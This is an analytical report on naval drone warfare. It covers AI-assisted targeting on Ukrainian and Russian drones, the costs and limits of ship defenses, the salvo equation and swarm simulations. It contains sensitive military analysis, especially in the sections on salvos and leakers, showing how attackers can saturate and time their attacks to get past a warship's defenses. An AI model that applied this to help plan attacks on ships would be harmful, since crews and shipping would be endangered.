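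In October 2025, Ivan Lukashevych, an SBU general, said that the agency's new Sea Baby drones have AI-assisted friend-or-foe targeting, according to Euronews (2025). "Assisted" suggests that an operator still chooses the target. Ukraine has not published any results showing how well the targeting works.

### Do the hit rates on land carry over to ships?

The best-known figures on software guidance are from Bondar's study, published in 2025. The table adds the average number of drones needed for each success:

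| Who or what steers the final approach | Success rate | Drones per success |
|---|---|---|
| Typical operator | 10–20% | 5–10 |
| Highly skilled operator | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| Software, after an operator confirms the target | 70–80% | 1.3–1.4 |

Nobody measured these rates in a controlled trial. Bondar interviewed people from several Ukrainian military organizations and companies, who agreed that the figures for software were correct. Some of these companies sell the software. Their agreement makes a large improvement believable, but the exact numbers could easily be too high.

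CSIS says the software raises an operator's hit rate three to four times, but the gain depends on skill and is largest for beginners. The CSIS figure is right for an operator who hits 20% of the time without the software, but one who goes from 15% to 75% hits five times as often. A highly skilled operator who already hits 40% of the time would do a little less than twice as well.

The figures are also for small aerial drones attacking targets on land, such as tanks and artillery, where a hit within a "reasonable radius" counts. A Ukrainian pilot whose unit had tested such a system told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly. But The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* relays a Reuters interview with another pilot, who believed he could not have hit a tank about 20 kilometers away without such a system.

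The gain is probably smaller at sea, because steering is not the main reason that drone boats fail.

At least half the boats sent against the *Ivanovets* and the *Kunikov* hit their targets with people steering, so even a 75% hit rate would have been at most one and a half times better. In less successful attacks, Russian aircraft and guns stopped many of the boats. Suppose that of ten boats, aircraft and guns destroy six, two lose their link or miss, and two hit. Software that fixed every steering failure would raise the hits from two to four, a valuable gain but far less than fivefold.

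CSIS describes sea drones as technically harder than aerial drones and in 2025 listed them among the challenges still ahead. Price is not the obstacle. One Ukrainian company makes a target-lock module for small aerial drones that costs $50–100. Even if a version for boats cost $10,000, it would add 4% to the price of a $250,000 boat and would pay for itself if it raised the hit rate from 50% to 52%.

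### AI in Ukrainian, Russian and Iranian weapons since 2025

On land, target locks have spread quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Trench Art dates the large-scale use of target locks to 2025 for small drones and 2026 for longer-range fixed-wing drones. The software usually takes over only for the last several hundred meters, according to *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026).

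Some newer weapons, such as the Hornet, have an optical system that can detect, track and engage targets autonomously. The Hornet can fly more than 200 kilometers. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that Ukraine used that number in three months, or about 110 a day. This does not show how often crews let the Hornet choose the target, but its capabilities suggest that a finding in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, that drones with machine vision could not distinguish targets on their own, is now out of date.

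Control of long-range drones has changed too. Ukraine uses one such drone, the Lyutyi, against Russian refineries, and in Bondar's study operators still mostly steered it by hand on its final approach. By June 2026 Ukraine's government was describing long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control at this stage, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026). On the way, they find their position by comparing roads, rivers and other features with satellite images. This works along a coast but not over open water, which has no such features.

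Russia has used machine vision on its Lancet drones since 2023. Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a summary of a later report by Bondar, describes how Russia tests available AI tools in combat and expands the use of those that work. This is good evidence of progress on land, but Russia's drone boats apparently still relied on satellite links in mid-2026.

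There is much less evidence about Iran's drones. It isn't publicly known how Iran steered those it sent at US destroyers in May 2026 or at the US-contracted ship in September.

### How much of the success came from autonomy

The drone boats that sank three Russian warships in early 2024 depended more on their satellite link than on their autopilot, so "cheap autonomy" describes them poorly. Without the link, the boats would have failed as they did in September 2022. Without an autopilot, operators could still have steered by hand for the whole crossing, though it would have been exhausting and they would have needed to work in shifts. At an early demonstration, the developers steered a boat by hand for about three hours to write an insult to a Russian warship across a reservoir.

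Intelligence and cheap hulls were just as important. Ukraine had to know where to wait for the *Ivanovets*, and it had to be able to afford losing up to ten boats in the attack on the *Kunikov*. When Ukrainska Pravda asked why the boats had begun to sink ships instead of only damaging them, Budanov credited better technology and more skillful operators, but also poorly trained Russian crews and luck.

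Even the underwater attack at Novorossiysk needed a lot of help. The Security Service of Ukraine says that it first hit an Il-38N patrol plane, which could have detected the approaching drone and was the only one of its type that Russia had in the Black Sea. The agency credits the success of the main attack to the loss of this plane.

Most of the weapons that found ships on their own were anti-ship missiles, which are not cheap. Mines are a cheap exception, but they need no terminal guidance because they detonate when ships come near them.

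Software has so far been most useful as a substitute for piloting skill. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use a drone's autonomous functions in less than a day, while flying one by hand takes many hours of practice. Ukraine already had skilled boat pilots when it sank the *Ivanovets*, so a reliable target lock would probably be more useful to an attacker that has boats but lacks skilled pilots.

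## Cheaper ways to defend a ship

Several weapons can stop a drone for a small fraction of what a Standard Missile costs. Most reach only a few kilometers, so they protect the ship that carries them but few others. Guided rockets can protect a much larger area, but only while an expensive aircraft is in the air to fire them.

In the table below, the rocket price comes from TWZ, the Coyote price from TWZ's *Coyote, Roadrunner Loitering Drone Interceptors To Arm U.S. Navy Destroyers*, and the Hellfire price from Task & Purpose. The shell price is an assumption, and most of the ranges are approximate.

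| Defense | Price per shot | Range against drones | Shots carried | Weather limits | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 76 mm or five-inch gun | $10,000 (assumed) | A few km | Usually hundreds | Few | Shot down drones in the Red Sea |
| Guided rocket from an aircraft | $18,000–25,000 | A few km from the aircraft | Up to 42 per jet | Cloud can block the laser | Main US fighter weapon against drones |
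| Coyote interceptor drone | About $100,000 | Perhaps 10–15 km | 4 or 8 per launcher | Few | Some successes, few details |
| Hellfire missile from a ship | About $150,000 | Perhaps 8 km | Not public | Few for the radar-guided type | No confirmed combat use from a destroyer |
| HELIOS laser | Under $1 of electricity | A few km at best | No fixed limit | Fog, rain, smoke, dust | Four drones in one test |
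| High-power microwaves | Very low | Short | No fixed limit | Few | No announced combat use at sea |
| Jamming | Very low | Varies | No fixed limit | Few | In use, results mostly secret |

### Guns on European warships

Naval guns can fire shells with proximity fuzes, small radio sensors that set off the shell when it passes close to a target. The gun therefore doesn't need a direct hit, which would be difficult against something as small as a Shahed.

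European warships provide some of the best public evidence of how well this works. On February 27, 2024, the German frigate *Hessen* shot down two Houthi drones about 20 minutes apart. It hit one with its 76-millimeter gun and the other with a Rolling Airframe Missile, a short-range weapon that costs just under $1 million. According to Janes, a defense news service, the crew used different weapons because the drones were at different distances. The drones came within about 3 kilometers before the ship fired, according to The National (2024), and a Shahed covers that distance in one minute.

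The Italian frigate *Virginio Fasan* also shot down a drone with its gun while protecting a merchant ship, according to *ITS Virginio Fasan shoots down one UAV* from EUNAVFOR Aspides, the European Union's naval mission in the Red Sea. A French frigate did the same in April 2025. According to The Aviationist (2025), the French ship may have used proximity-fuzed shells that scatter metal balls.

The French frigate *Alsace* faced at least six drone attacks and three ballistic missile attacks in 71 days, according to TWZ's *French Frigate Captain Describes Frenetic Red Sea Combat*. The crew used nearly every weapon it had, including Aster missiles, the 76-millimeter gun and heavy machine guns. The ship's helicopter also shot down a drone with its machine gun.

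A helicopter already in the air is a good, cheap defense against some drones. On March 20, 2024, a French destroyer detected a drone threatening merchant ships and guided its helicopter to it, and the helicopter shot it down, according to EUNAVFOR Aspides' *French helicopter destroys Houthi attack UAV*. The bullets cost very little, and the helicopter could protect ships beyond the reach of the destroyer's guns. But a helicopter can't catch a jet-powered drone flying at 500 kilometers per hour.

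European ships still needed costly missiles. *Alsace* used the Aster 30, which costs about $2 million, against ballistic missiles. The British frigate HMS *Richmond* shot down two drones with Sea Ceptor missiles, according to TWZ.

### The failures on *Iver Huitfeldt*

On March 9, 2024, the Danish frigate *Iver Huitfeldt* faced a group of 15 Houthi drones. It shot down four, but its missiles and guns both malfunctioned, according to Naval News' *Danish Frigate Cuts Red Sea Mission Short After Technical Issues* (2024).

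After the crew fired the first Sea Sparrow, a launcher fault stopped them from firing another for 30 minutes. The crew then accidentally triggered a second error in the ship's command system, according to a Danish government report described by Defense News (2024). An American warship had to provide protective radar coverage.

The crew still had the 76-millimeter guns, but the captain estimated that about half the shells exploded too early, close to the ship. The shells were more than 30 years old and had newer proximity fuzes, which the captain considered unsuitable for combat, according to The Maritime Executive. He also warned that the ship could run out of ammunition because each drone took so many more shells.

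Investigators found that shells from the same batches had not shown this problem in test firings. But the Danish defense ministry's procurement agency already knew about a software weakness that could lock up the data link between the radar and the weapons. The crew had trouble with the link at least twice during training in December 2023.

*Hessen* mistakenly fired two SM-2 missiles at an American Reaper drone, which survived only because both missiles malfunctioned. These incidents show that a navy should test its cheap ammunition as thoroughly as its expensive missiles, because a crew may suddenly have to rely on it alone. They don't show that guns are worse than missiles, since both failed.

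### Why a gun protects one ship better than a convoy

Suppose a gun can engage drones out to 5 kilometers, needs 15 seconds for each attempt, and succeeds half the time. A Shahed flying at the ship takes 100 seconds to cover that distance. The crew gets six attempts, which gives them a 98% chance of stopping it.

Now suppose the drone is attacking a merchant ship 4 kilometers from the warship, coming from the far side. The gun can reach the drone only during the last kilometer of its approach, which takes 20 seconds. The crew gets one attempt, and the chance of stopping the drone falls to 50%.

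A faster drone causes a similar problem even when it attacks the warship itself. At 500 kilometers per hour, it crosses the 5 kilometers in 36 seconds, so the crew gets two attempts and a 75% chance of stopping it.

An SM-2 avoids these limits because it has a longer range. That range also gives the crew time to fire again or switch to the gun if the radar detects the drone early.

### Guided rockets from aircraft

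The most successful cheap weapon against drones is an old unguided rocket fitted with a laser guidance kit, called the Advanced Precision Kill Weapon System (APKWS). The military first used it in 2012 against ground targets. The version for shooting down drones has a proximity fuze and different guidance software.

US F-16s first used the rockets against drones in 2024. By November 2026, the rockets were the main weapon that US and allied fighters used against one-way attack drones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *WORLD* (2026). Shaw Air Force Base, home to a US F-16 unit, reports that jets used them dozens of times against drones in the Red Sea.

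The rockets also let a jet shoot down more drones per flight. When F-15Es defended Israel from Iran in April 2024, each carried up to eight air-to-air missiles. An F-15E with six rocket pods can carry 42 rockets as well as eight missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Release First Images of an F-15E Strike Eagle* (2025).

An aircraft has to keep a laser on the drone until the rocket arrives. F-16s have worked in pairs to do this, but the second crew member in an F-15E can aim the laser while the pilot flies. Cloud or fog can block the laser. The jet also has to get within a few kilometers of each drone, so a large salvo spread over a wide area could overwhelm a small patrol.

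The rockets are a poor substitute for a ship's missiles when no aircraft are nearby to fire them. Aircraft also have to leave to refuel and reload, while a ship's guns and missiles are always on board.

### Interceptor drones and small missiles

An interceptor drone chases an attacking drone and destroys it. The US Navy's main interceptor drone is the small, jet-powered Coyote Block 2. Anduril's Roadrunner-M costs more, in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

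By April 2026, four US destroyers had new eight-cell Coyote launchers, and at least two others had received an earlier four-cell version, according to TWZ's *Navy Rushing To Arm Carrier Strike Groups With Hellfire Missiles*. Sailors can move the launchers to another ship after a deployment, so the Navy doesn't need to buy one for every destroyer.

In *U.S. Navy Installs More Counter-UAS Systems On Destroyers*, Everstine attributes the expansion to "some real-world successes in the Middle East". These successes are better evidence than a test, but we can't yet calculate a success rate because public reports don't give the number of drones these interceptors destroyed or the number of attempts they needed.

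The Navy has also paid for ship-launched Longbow Hellfires for two carrier groups. These are radar-guided versions of a missile normally fired from helicopters. Budget documents don't list which ships received the launchers. A future frigate might carry 48 Hellfires in a container, which would make them much more useful against large attacks.

These interceptors can reach drones beyond the range of the ship's guns, but an eight-cell launcher can engage only four drones if the crew fires two Coyotes at each. Two Coyotes cost about 6 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed, while two SM-2s cost about 145 times as much.

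### Lasers

A laser weapon keeps a beam on a drone until it burns through a critical part. Suppose a 60-kilowatt beam needs 10 seconds and the weapon turns a third of its electricity into light. Each shot then uses about half a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which costs well under a dollar, not counting the price of the laser itself.

The US Navy has put lasers on nine destroyers, but only USS *Preble* has one that can destroy a drone, the 60-kilowatt HELIOS. Ellis-Jones (2026), in *These American Destroyers Are Equipped With Laser Weapons*, found that the other eight received ODIN, a low-power laser that blinds cameras and infrared sensors. The Navy later moved one of the ODIN lasers ashore for training.

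*Preble* shot down four drones with its HELIOS laser in a 2025 test. TWZ's *USS Preble Used HELIOS Laser To Zap Four Drones In Expanding Testing* points out that the Navy has not disclosed how far away the drones were, how long the laser took to destroy each one, or how quickly it moved to the next. These details matter because one laser can engage only one target at a time.

Suppose a laser has a range of 3 kilometers and needs 15 seconds per drone, including the time to move between targets. A Shahed takes 60 seconds to cover that distance, so the laser can stop four that arrive together. Against drones flying at 500 kilometers per hour, it has less than 22 seconds and can stop only one. Fog, smoke or rain could prevent it from stopping any drones in either case.

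USS *Spruance*, a destroyer with ODIN, fought in the war with Iran. *US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports that the ship destroyed 12 drones and four cruise missiles during a 12-month deployment. The Navy has not disclosed which weapons the ship used, and an official declined to discuss whether ships had used lasers against Iranian forces. ODIN may have helped, but it could not have destroyed the drones itself because it only blinds their sensors.

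ODIN could be especially useful against drones with machine vision, which jamming alone may not stop. If ODIN's laser blinds the camera when the drone is 3 kilometers away, a ship moving at 30 knots can travel about 900 meters before the drone arrives. The laser would not affect a drone that navigates by satellite signals or finds its target by radar.

On land, the US military used a laser to shoot down three drug cartel drones in Texas in August 2026 (Stone, 2026, *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border*). Lasers are harder to use on a ship because it rolls and salt water gets into delicate parts. Admiral Daryl Caudle, the head of the US Navy, wants lasers and similar weapons to become the first choice against anything in sight of a ship, but in 2025 he said he was "embarrassed" by the Navy's progress.

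In 2024, Britain planned to have lasers on its ships by 2027, according to *British Navy ships to carry drone-zapping lasers by 2027* (Sprenger, 2024). For now, lasers are a promising extra layer of defense, but they are not a reason for ships to carry fewer missiles.

### Microwaves and jamming

A high-power microwave weapon damages a drone's electronics with a burst of radio energy. Its beam can be wide enough to hit several drones at once, which could make it much better than a laser against a swarm. But the energy spreads quickly with distance, and it may disrupt friendly electronics nearby. The US Navy is pursuing these weapons, but no navy appears to have announced using one to defend a ship in combat.

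Jamming is already in regular use and needs no ammunition, but it can interfere with friendly ships and aircraft. Crews often can't tell whether it worked until the drone turns away or crashes, so relying on it alone is risky.

### Stopping drone boats

The cost of each shot is much less of a problem against drone boats. A $150,000 Hellfire costs less than a $250,000 Magura, an exchange ratio of 0.6 to 1, and even two Hellfires cost only slightly more than the boat. The hard part is finding the boat early enough to fire at it.

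A helicopter helps most because it can carry a radar far above the water. At 300 meters, its radar horizon for a boat half a meter high is about 74 kilometers, compared with 19 kilometers for a ship's radar. A Magura at top speed takes 57 minutes to cover 74 kilometers. Waves can still hide the boat, but the helicopter has much longer to find it than the ship would and can attack it far from the ship.

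Russia's helicopters stopped many Ukrainian boats until Ukraine armed some boats with anti-aircraft missiles. Aerial drones can threaten helicopters too. An Iranian drone brought down a US Army Apache in June 2026, according to *'They got very lucky,' Trump says of downed Apache helicopter's crew* (Noury, 2026). Uncrewed aircraft could do more of the searching, with helicopters attacking only after they find a boat.

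If a boat gets through, the ship's smaller guns are the next defense. Many US ships have 25- or 30-millimeter automatic cannons. Suppose one of these guns can hit boats out to 2 kilometers and needs 20 seconds for each. A Magura covers that distance in 92 seconds, so the gun could stop four boats. Ukraine sent six against the *Ivanovets* and up to ten against the *Tsezar Kunikov*. Guns on both sides of the ship help when boats come from several directions, but only if the crew sees the boats in time.

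HELIOS can also burn holes in small boats. The US Coast Guard is interested in using lasers against aerial drones and drone boats, but in August 2026 it was still asking companies what they could offer, according to Naval Today's *US Coast Guard explores laser weapons against drones and USVs* (2026).

Barriers work only in port or around a stationary target. Guns have to cover them, or an attacker can use one boat to breach the barrier and let the rest through.

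At sea, uncrewed escort boats could do part of the same job. An escort with a camera and a machine gun, 3 kilometers from the ship, could detect a Magura more than two minutes before it reached the ship and block its path without risking a crew. But this is still mostly an idea, and there is no public record of an uncrewed boat protecting a warship from a drone boat. The Navy boat that rescued the Apache's crew, made by the Texas company Saronic, had been in the region since March 2026 (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*).

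### What it costs to stop 20 drones

Suppose 20 Shahed drones, worth $700,000 in all, attack a group of ships. A destroyer could fire two SM-2 missiles at each drone. Alternatively, aircraft could stop 14 with two rockets per drone, guns could stop four with ten shells per drone, and the destroyer could use SM-2s only on the last two.

| Defense | Drones stopped | Shots fired | Price per shot | Cost |
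|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM-2s alone | 20 | 40 | $2.53 million | $101.2 million |
| Mixed: rockets | 14 | 28 | $25,000 | $0.7 million |
| Mixed: guns | 4 | 40 | $10,000 (assumed) | $0.4 million |
| Mixed: SM-2s | 2 | 4 | $2.53 million | $10.1 million |
| Mixed total | 20 | 72 | — | $11.2 million |

The mixed defense costs about a ninth as much, and the exchange ratio falls from 145:1 to 16:1. The four SM-2s account for 90% of the remaining cost. If half the shells failed, as on *Iver Huitfeldt*, the guns would need 40 more, which would add only $400,000. Losing time while the drones kept coming would be a bigger danger than the added cost.

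These figures leave out the cost of keeping the ship and aircraft there. Suppose the destroyer costs $250,000 a day to run and two jets are always in the air, at $40,000 an hour each, including their share of the tankers that refuel them. The jets would cost $57.6 million a month and the ship $7.5 million.

If the 20 drones are the only ones to attack that month, the missile defense costs $108.7 million in total and the mixed defense $76.3 million. The mixed defense is still cheaper, but by less than a third rather than almost nine-tenths. The air patrol would save much more than it cost if an attack of this size came every week, but it would lose money if one came only every two months.

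The jets may also need a carrier if there is no friendly airfield nearby. RUSI notes that carrier aircraft are easier to reload than a destroyer, but the United States then has to keep a carrier in the region. At an assumed $7 million a day, the carrier and its escorts would cost $210 million a month, about twice as much as defending the ships with missiles alone. Only part of that cost should count toward drone defense, since the carrier does many other things, but keeping it there makes it unavailable to other regions.

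The case for the mixed defense is stronger if missiles are scarce. It uses four SM-2s instead of 40, which leaves the destroyer with many more interceptors for cruise and ballistic missiles. The Pentagon's 2026 budget funded only 139 SM-6s, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Seeks Over 600 Surface-to-Air Missiles in Budget Request*. Replacing the 40 missiles with SM-6s after one attack by 20 drones would take 29% of that year's order.

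## Does cheap mass favor the attacker?

Cheaper shots let the defender afford a long campaign, but they don't determine whether an attack succeeds. Cheap mass means using many inexpensive, fairly accurate weapons instead of a few costly ones. Ukraine used it to sink three Russian warships in five weeks, but the Houthis used it for 15 months without hitting a US warship.

### The five cases side by side

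The table takes the best-documented attacks from each case and prices drone boats at $250,000 each.

| | US warships, Red Sea, 2023–25 | Merchant ships, Red Sea, from 2023 | Three Russian ships, Black Sea, 2024 | *Merkury*, Benghazi, 2026 | US destroyers, Hormuz, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Houthi drones and missiles | Houthi drones, missiles, drone boats, gunmen | Ukrainian drone boats | Ukrainian drone boats | Iranian drones, missiles, small boats |
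| Defenses | Missiles, guns, jamming, aircraft | A few guards at most, sometimes an escort | Mostly guns | Ship's guns, Libyan forces | Missiles, guns, jamming, aircraft |
| Alertness | High | Mixed | Poor on the *Ivanovets*, less clear on the others | Unknown | High |
| Distance from shore | Varied | Varied (*Tutor*: 124 km from Hodeidah) | Close to Russian-held coast | At the pier | Perhaps 30 km or less |
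| Share that got through | No hits in about 200 attacks | About 1 weapon in 9 by early 2024 | 13 or 14 of up to 21 boats | 2 of at least 6, or nearly all | No confirmed hits, number sent unknown |
| Cost to attacker | Unknown | Unknown | Up to $5.3 million | About $1.5 million | Unknown |
| Cost to defender | About $650 million in ships' missiles | Four ships, insurance, detours | Perhaps $235 million | About $200 million | Unknown |
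| Result | No ship hit | Four sunk, traffic down by more than half | All three sunk | Sunk | No ship hit |

The Black Sea column flatters the attacker because it leaves out Ukraine's failed attacks.

The ships differed most clearly in how many defenses the attackers had to pass. The three Russian ships relied mainly on guns, and the merchant ships had almost no defenses. The American ships could start shooting when the attackers were tens of kilometers away, and could try another weapon if they missed.

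The type of weapon also mattered. Most of the ships that sank were hit at the waterline by large charges, usually several. The *Naro-Fominsk* and the *Admiral Essen* stayed afloat after aerial drones hit them, and the *Al Madinah* and the *Cordelia Moon* each survived a hit from a drone boat.

Distance from shore explains much less. The destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz survived very close to a hostile coast, while the three Russian ships sank near a Russian-held coast.

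The defenders' alertness is harder to judge. At a CSIS event in 2025, Stacie Pettyjohn said it was "a bit of a mixed bag" whether the Ukrainian victories came from good technology or poor Russian defense. The moderator pointed to the video of the attack on the *Olenegorsky Gornyak*, in which the drone boat approaches slowly and nobody visibly tries to stop it.

These comparisons are seriously limited because the well-defended ships mostly faced aerial drones and missiles, while the poorly defended ones mostly faced drone boats. None of the five cases includes a large group of drone boats attacking an alert US destroyer, so we can't tell from them whether the destroyers survived because of their defenses or because of the Houthis' choice of weapons.

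### The salvo equation

Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain who taught at the Naval Postgraduate School, developed an equation for missile battles that also works for drones. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, gives it in this form:

*ΔB = (αA − b₃B) ÷ b₁*

The attacker has *A* units that each send *α* accurate shots. The defender has *B* ships that each stop *b₃* of those shots, and *b₁* hits put one ship out of action. In words:

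*ships disabled = (attackers on target − attackers stopped) ÷ hits needed to disable one ship*

The result is the number of ships that can no longer fight, so it can't be less than zero or more than the number of ships present. Sinking a ship takes roughly two to four times as much explosive as leaving it unable to fight.

Hughes assumes that the defenders stop every accurate shot up to a limit, and that every one beyond it hits. This makes a salvo very different from a gun battle, in which each side gradually wears the other down. The U.S. Naval Institute's *punching combats equations* (1991) describes salvos as pulses of combat power.

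Suppose three ships can each stop four drone boats, and two hits disable a ship:

| Boats on target | Boats stopped | Hits | Ships disabled | Cost of boats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | $1.5 million |
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $3 million |
| 14 | 12 | 2 | 1 | $3.5 million |
| 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 | $4 million |
| 18 | 12 | 6 | 3 | $4.5 million |

An attacker that raises its spending from $3 million to $4.5 million goes from disabling no ships to disabling all of them. The defender can gain just as suddenly, since all 18 boats would fail if each ship could stop six instead of four.

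Hughes later added a multiplier between 0 and 1 for the defenders' alertness. If the crews in the example are half ready, they stop six boats in total, and 12 boats are enough to disable all three ships. The attacker can then spend $1.5 million less on boats than it would need to against fully alert crews.

The example also assumes that each ship's guns can protect the other ships, but guns that reach only a few kilometers often can't. If the attacker sends ten boats at one ship and its neighbors can't help, six get through, and two are enough to disable it.

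The equation fits the Black Sea attacks fairly well. The *Tsezar Kunikov*'s crew destroyed four boats before a fifth hit the ship. If four was the crew's limit, an attack with three or four boats would have failed, as the attack on the *Ivan Khurs* did in 2023. An attack with seven boats would have cost $1.75 million, and three of them would have hit.

But the equation is easy to fit to a battle after the fact. Hughes describes a 1990 thesis by Thomas Beall, who tested this kind of model on 14 battles from the two world wars. The models reproduced the battles well when Beall entered the actual hit rates and numbers of ships that fought. Nobody knows these inputs before a battle, so the models had almost no predictive power.

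The number of hits a ship can take is particularly uncertain. Another study that Hughes summarizes found that similar amounts of explosive did very different amounts of damage. It also found that large ships could take more hits than small ones, but far fewer than their size would suggest. A destroyer many times heavier than the *Ivanovets* would therefore not withstand proportionally more hits.

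Hughes's model describes two fleets firing at each other, so it has a matching equation for the attacker's losses. Ukraine's boats were themselves the munitions, and their operators were ashore, so the Russian ships had nothing valuable to shoot back at. A defender can only change this by attacking launch sites or factories, as the United States did in Yemen and Iran.

The danger from small boats predates drones. In 1991 a lieutenant who had served on a frigate escorting tankers in the Persian Gulf used the salvo equation to study attacks by small, fast, crewed boats. The figures were classified, but Hughes gives the general conclusion that a single frigate or destroyer is in trouble against even a modest number of boats. To win, the ship has to find the boats first, for example with helicopters, and attack before they do.

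### What one leaker costs

In the salvo equation, an attack too small to saturate the defenses never gets anything through. Real defenses sometimes miss, so a few attackers leak even when the crew has time to engage them all. If each has the same chance of getting through, then:

*cost per leaker = price of one attacker ÷ chance that it gets through*

| Share stopped | Cost per leaker, $35,000 drone | Cost per leaker, $250,000 boat | Chance that at least 3 of 20 get through |
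|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $70,000 | $500,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | $350,000 | $2.5 million | 32% |
| 99% | $3.5 million | $25 million | 0.1% |

If a defense stops 99% of boats instead of 90%, the attacker must spend ten times as much for each boat that gets through. The improvement matters even more if the attacker needs several hits in the same attack. The chance that at least three of 20 boats get through falls by a factor of more than 300.

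Whether the attack is still worth the money depends on the target. If the defense stops 99% of the boats, getting three through costs $75 million, slightly more than the *Ivanovets* was worth. If five hits would sink a $2.5 billion destroyer, the boats would cost $125 million, or 5% of the destroyer's price.

The high cost of getting each boat through the defenses doesn't by itself protect a very expensive ship. The number of boats needed is a bigger obstacle. If the defenses stop 99% of them, the attacker needs about 500 to get five through, several times as many as Ukraine was publicly known to have built by early 2024. The attacker would also have to launch and guide them close enough together in time that the ship couldn't withdraw for repairs between hits.

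### Where independence fails

These calculations assume that each attacker's chance of getting through is independent of the others. This assumption fails under saturation, because a crew busy with one boat can't shoot at the next. *Multi-ship cooperative air defense model based on queuing theory* (2022) models this with the mathematics of waiting lines. In its model, the chance of penetration depends partly on how fast the attacker launches missiles and how many interceptor units the ships have.

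A simpler model shows how much timing matters. A ship has two guns that never miss but need 30 seconds for each boat, so any boat that arrives while both guns are busy gets through. If boats arrive at random, at an average of one a minute, about 8% get through, and the attacker spends $3.3 million for each one that does. At an average of four a minute, 40% of the same boats get through, and the cost of each falls to $625,000, about a fifth as much.

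Shared equipment also weakens a defense because one failure can let many boats through. Suppose a defense normally stops 99% of boats, but on one night in 20 its main radar fails and it stops only half. The chance that at least three of 20 boats get through on a given night rises from 0.1% to about 5%, almost entirely because of the nights when the radar fails. Failures do happen together, as when the missiles and guns on *Iver Huitfeldt* both malfunctioned in the same engagement.

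The attackers can also help one another, as when the first boat slows the ship or breaks through a harbor boom. But they also share weaknesses, and Ukraine's first mission failed when all five boats lost the same satellite link. Weapons that choose their own targets can also waste shots. Hughes describes a 1990 study that simulated 275 battles with 1,900 missiles. The results differed from the salvo equation partly because missiles doubled up on some targets. Ukraine's operators could avoid this by sending boats in one after another and watching what each one did.

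### Three simulations of drones against drones

Three studies published in 2026 simulated drones defending against a swarm of attackers. None included a ship's missiles and guns, so they are better evidence of which factors matter than of how many weapons a navy needs.

*Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* (Walton, Kaminer and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated battles in which one group of armed drones attacks a valuable target and another defends it. The attackers tried to fly around the defenders. A computer had planned the defenders' routes in advance to give the target the best chance of survival. In the largest run, 2,066 attackers faced 200 defenders with equally good weapons, and the attackers were certain to win. The researchers used this run to test their methods and did not calculate how many defenders would have been enough.

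Walton and colleagues used two approximations to calculate how many defenders a target needs against 50 attackers. If the attackers' weapons had 10% more range than the defenders', the target needed 52 or 65 defenders, depending on the approximation. If the defenders had the 10% advantage, it needed only 37 or 30. A third approximation gave 21 in both cases, but only because the attackers kept avoiding defenders that were almost certainly already destroyed. Walton and colleagues caution that nobody has calibrated these numbers against real drones.

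*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (Clark, Mudrik and colleagues, 2026) also found that range mattered greatly. In one run, 40 attackers beat 40 identically armed defenders, apparently because the attackers flew around the defenders, who then had to chase them. Across many runs, the number of defenders needed rose in direct proportion to the number of attackers. But when the defenders' weapon range fell below a critical level, the attacking swarm became as hard to stop as one 10 to 100 times larger.

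A higher rate of fire only partly made up for short range. The paper compares two types of defending drone against 50 attackers, one that fires twice as fast and another that has 50% more range. By its formula, the defender needs about 99 of the fast-firing type or 83 of the long-range type.

If the number of defenders needed stays proportional to the number of attackers, the results of Walton and colleagues suggest that stopping 2,066 attackers would take between 1,200 and 2,700 defenders. This is a very long extrapolation from 50 attackers. Still, a ratio of about one to one would be far better for a navy than firing two SM-2s at every drone, if the defending drones cost about the same as the attackers.

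The third study, Allen (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*, is about tactics. In each run, 8 to 12 attackers flew toward several targets, and 10 to 16 interceptors tried to stop them all. The attackers flew at 45–55 meters per second, about the speed of a Shahed, and the interceptors at 70–80. The table shows the results when the attackers made evasive turns:

| Interceptor tactics | Average share of attackers stopped | Runs in which all were stopped |
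|---|---|---|
| Each chases the nearest attacker | 80.2% | 14.6% |
| A coordinator spreads them over all attackers | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| The coordinator also plans for the attackers' best moves | 99.1% | 96.8% |

The interceptors stopped four-fifths of the attackers, but at least one attacker got through in about 85% of the runs. Most of the improvement came from preventing two interceptors from chasing the same attacker while another flew past. The more sophisticated planning added only 2.2 percentage points, but that eliminated about 40% of the remaining failures.

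Over a long campaign of 30 attacks, even that small gain would reduce the chance of at least one failure from 81% to 62%.

The assumptions strongly favor the defense. The coordinator always knows where every drone is and can always communicate with the interceptors. The attackers turn on a fixed schedule and can't see the interceptors coming. Allen also left out attackers faster than the interceptors, such as the jet-powered drones that Russia and Ukraine now use.

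### The argument over offense and defense

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024) that militaries no longer have to choose between a few accurate weapons and many inaccurate ones. Cheap electronics and commercial manufacturing have made accurate weapons affordable in large numbers, even for small states and armed groups.

The cases support him on access. Ukraine had almost no navy, and the Houthis were not a recognized state, yet both could threaten ships hundreds of kilometers away. The cases are weaker evidence that mass matters. Ukraine used groups of five to ten boats, good intelligence and skilled pilots to sink the three ships. Iran fired 2,000 drones in four days, but mostly at targets on land.

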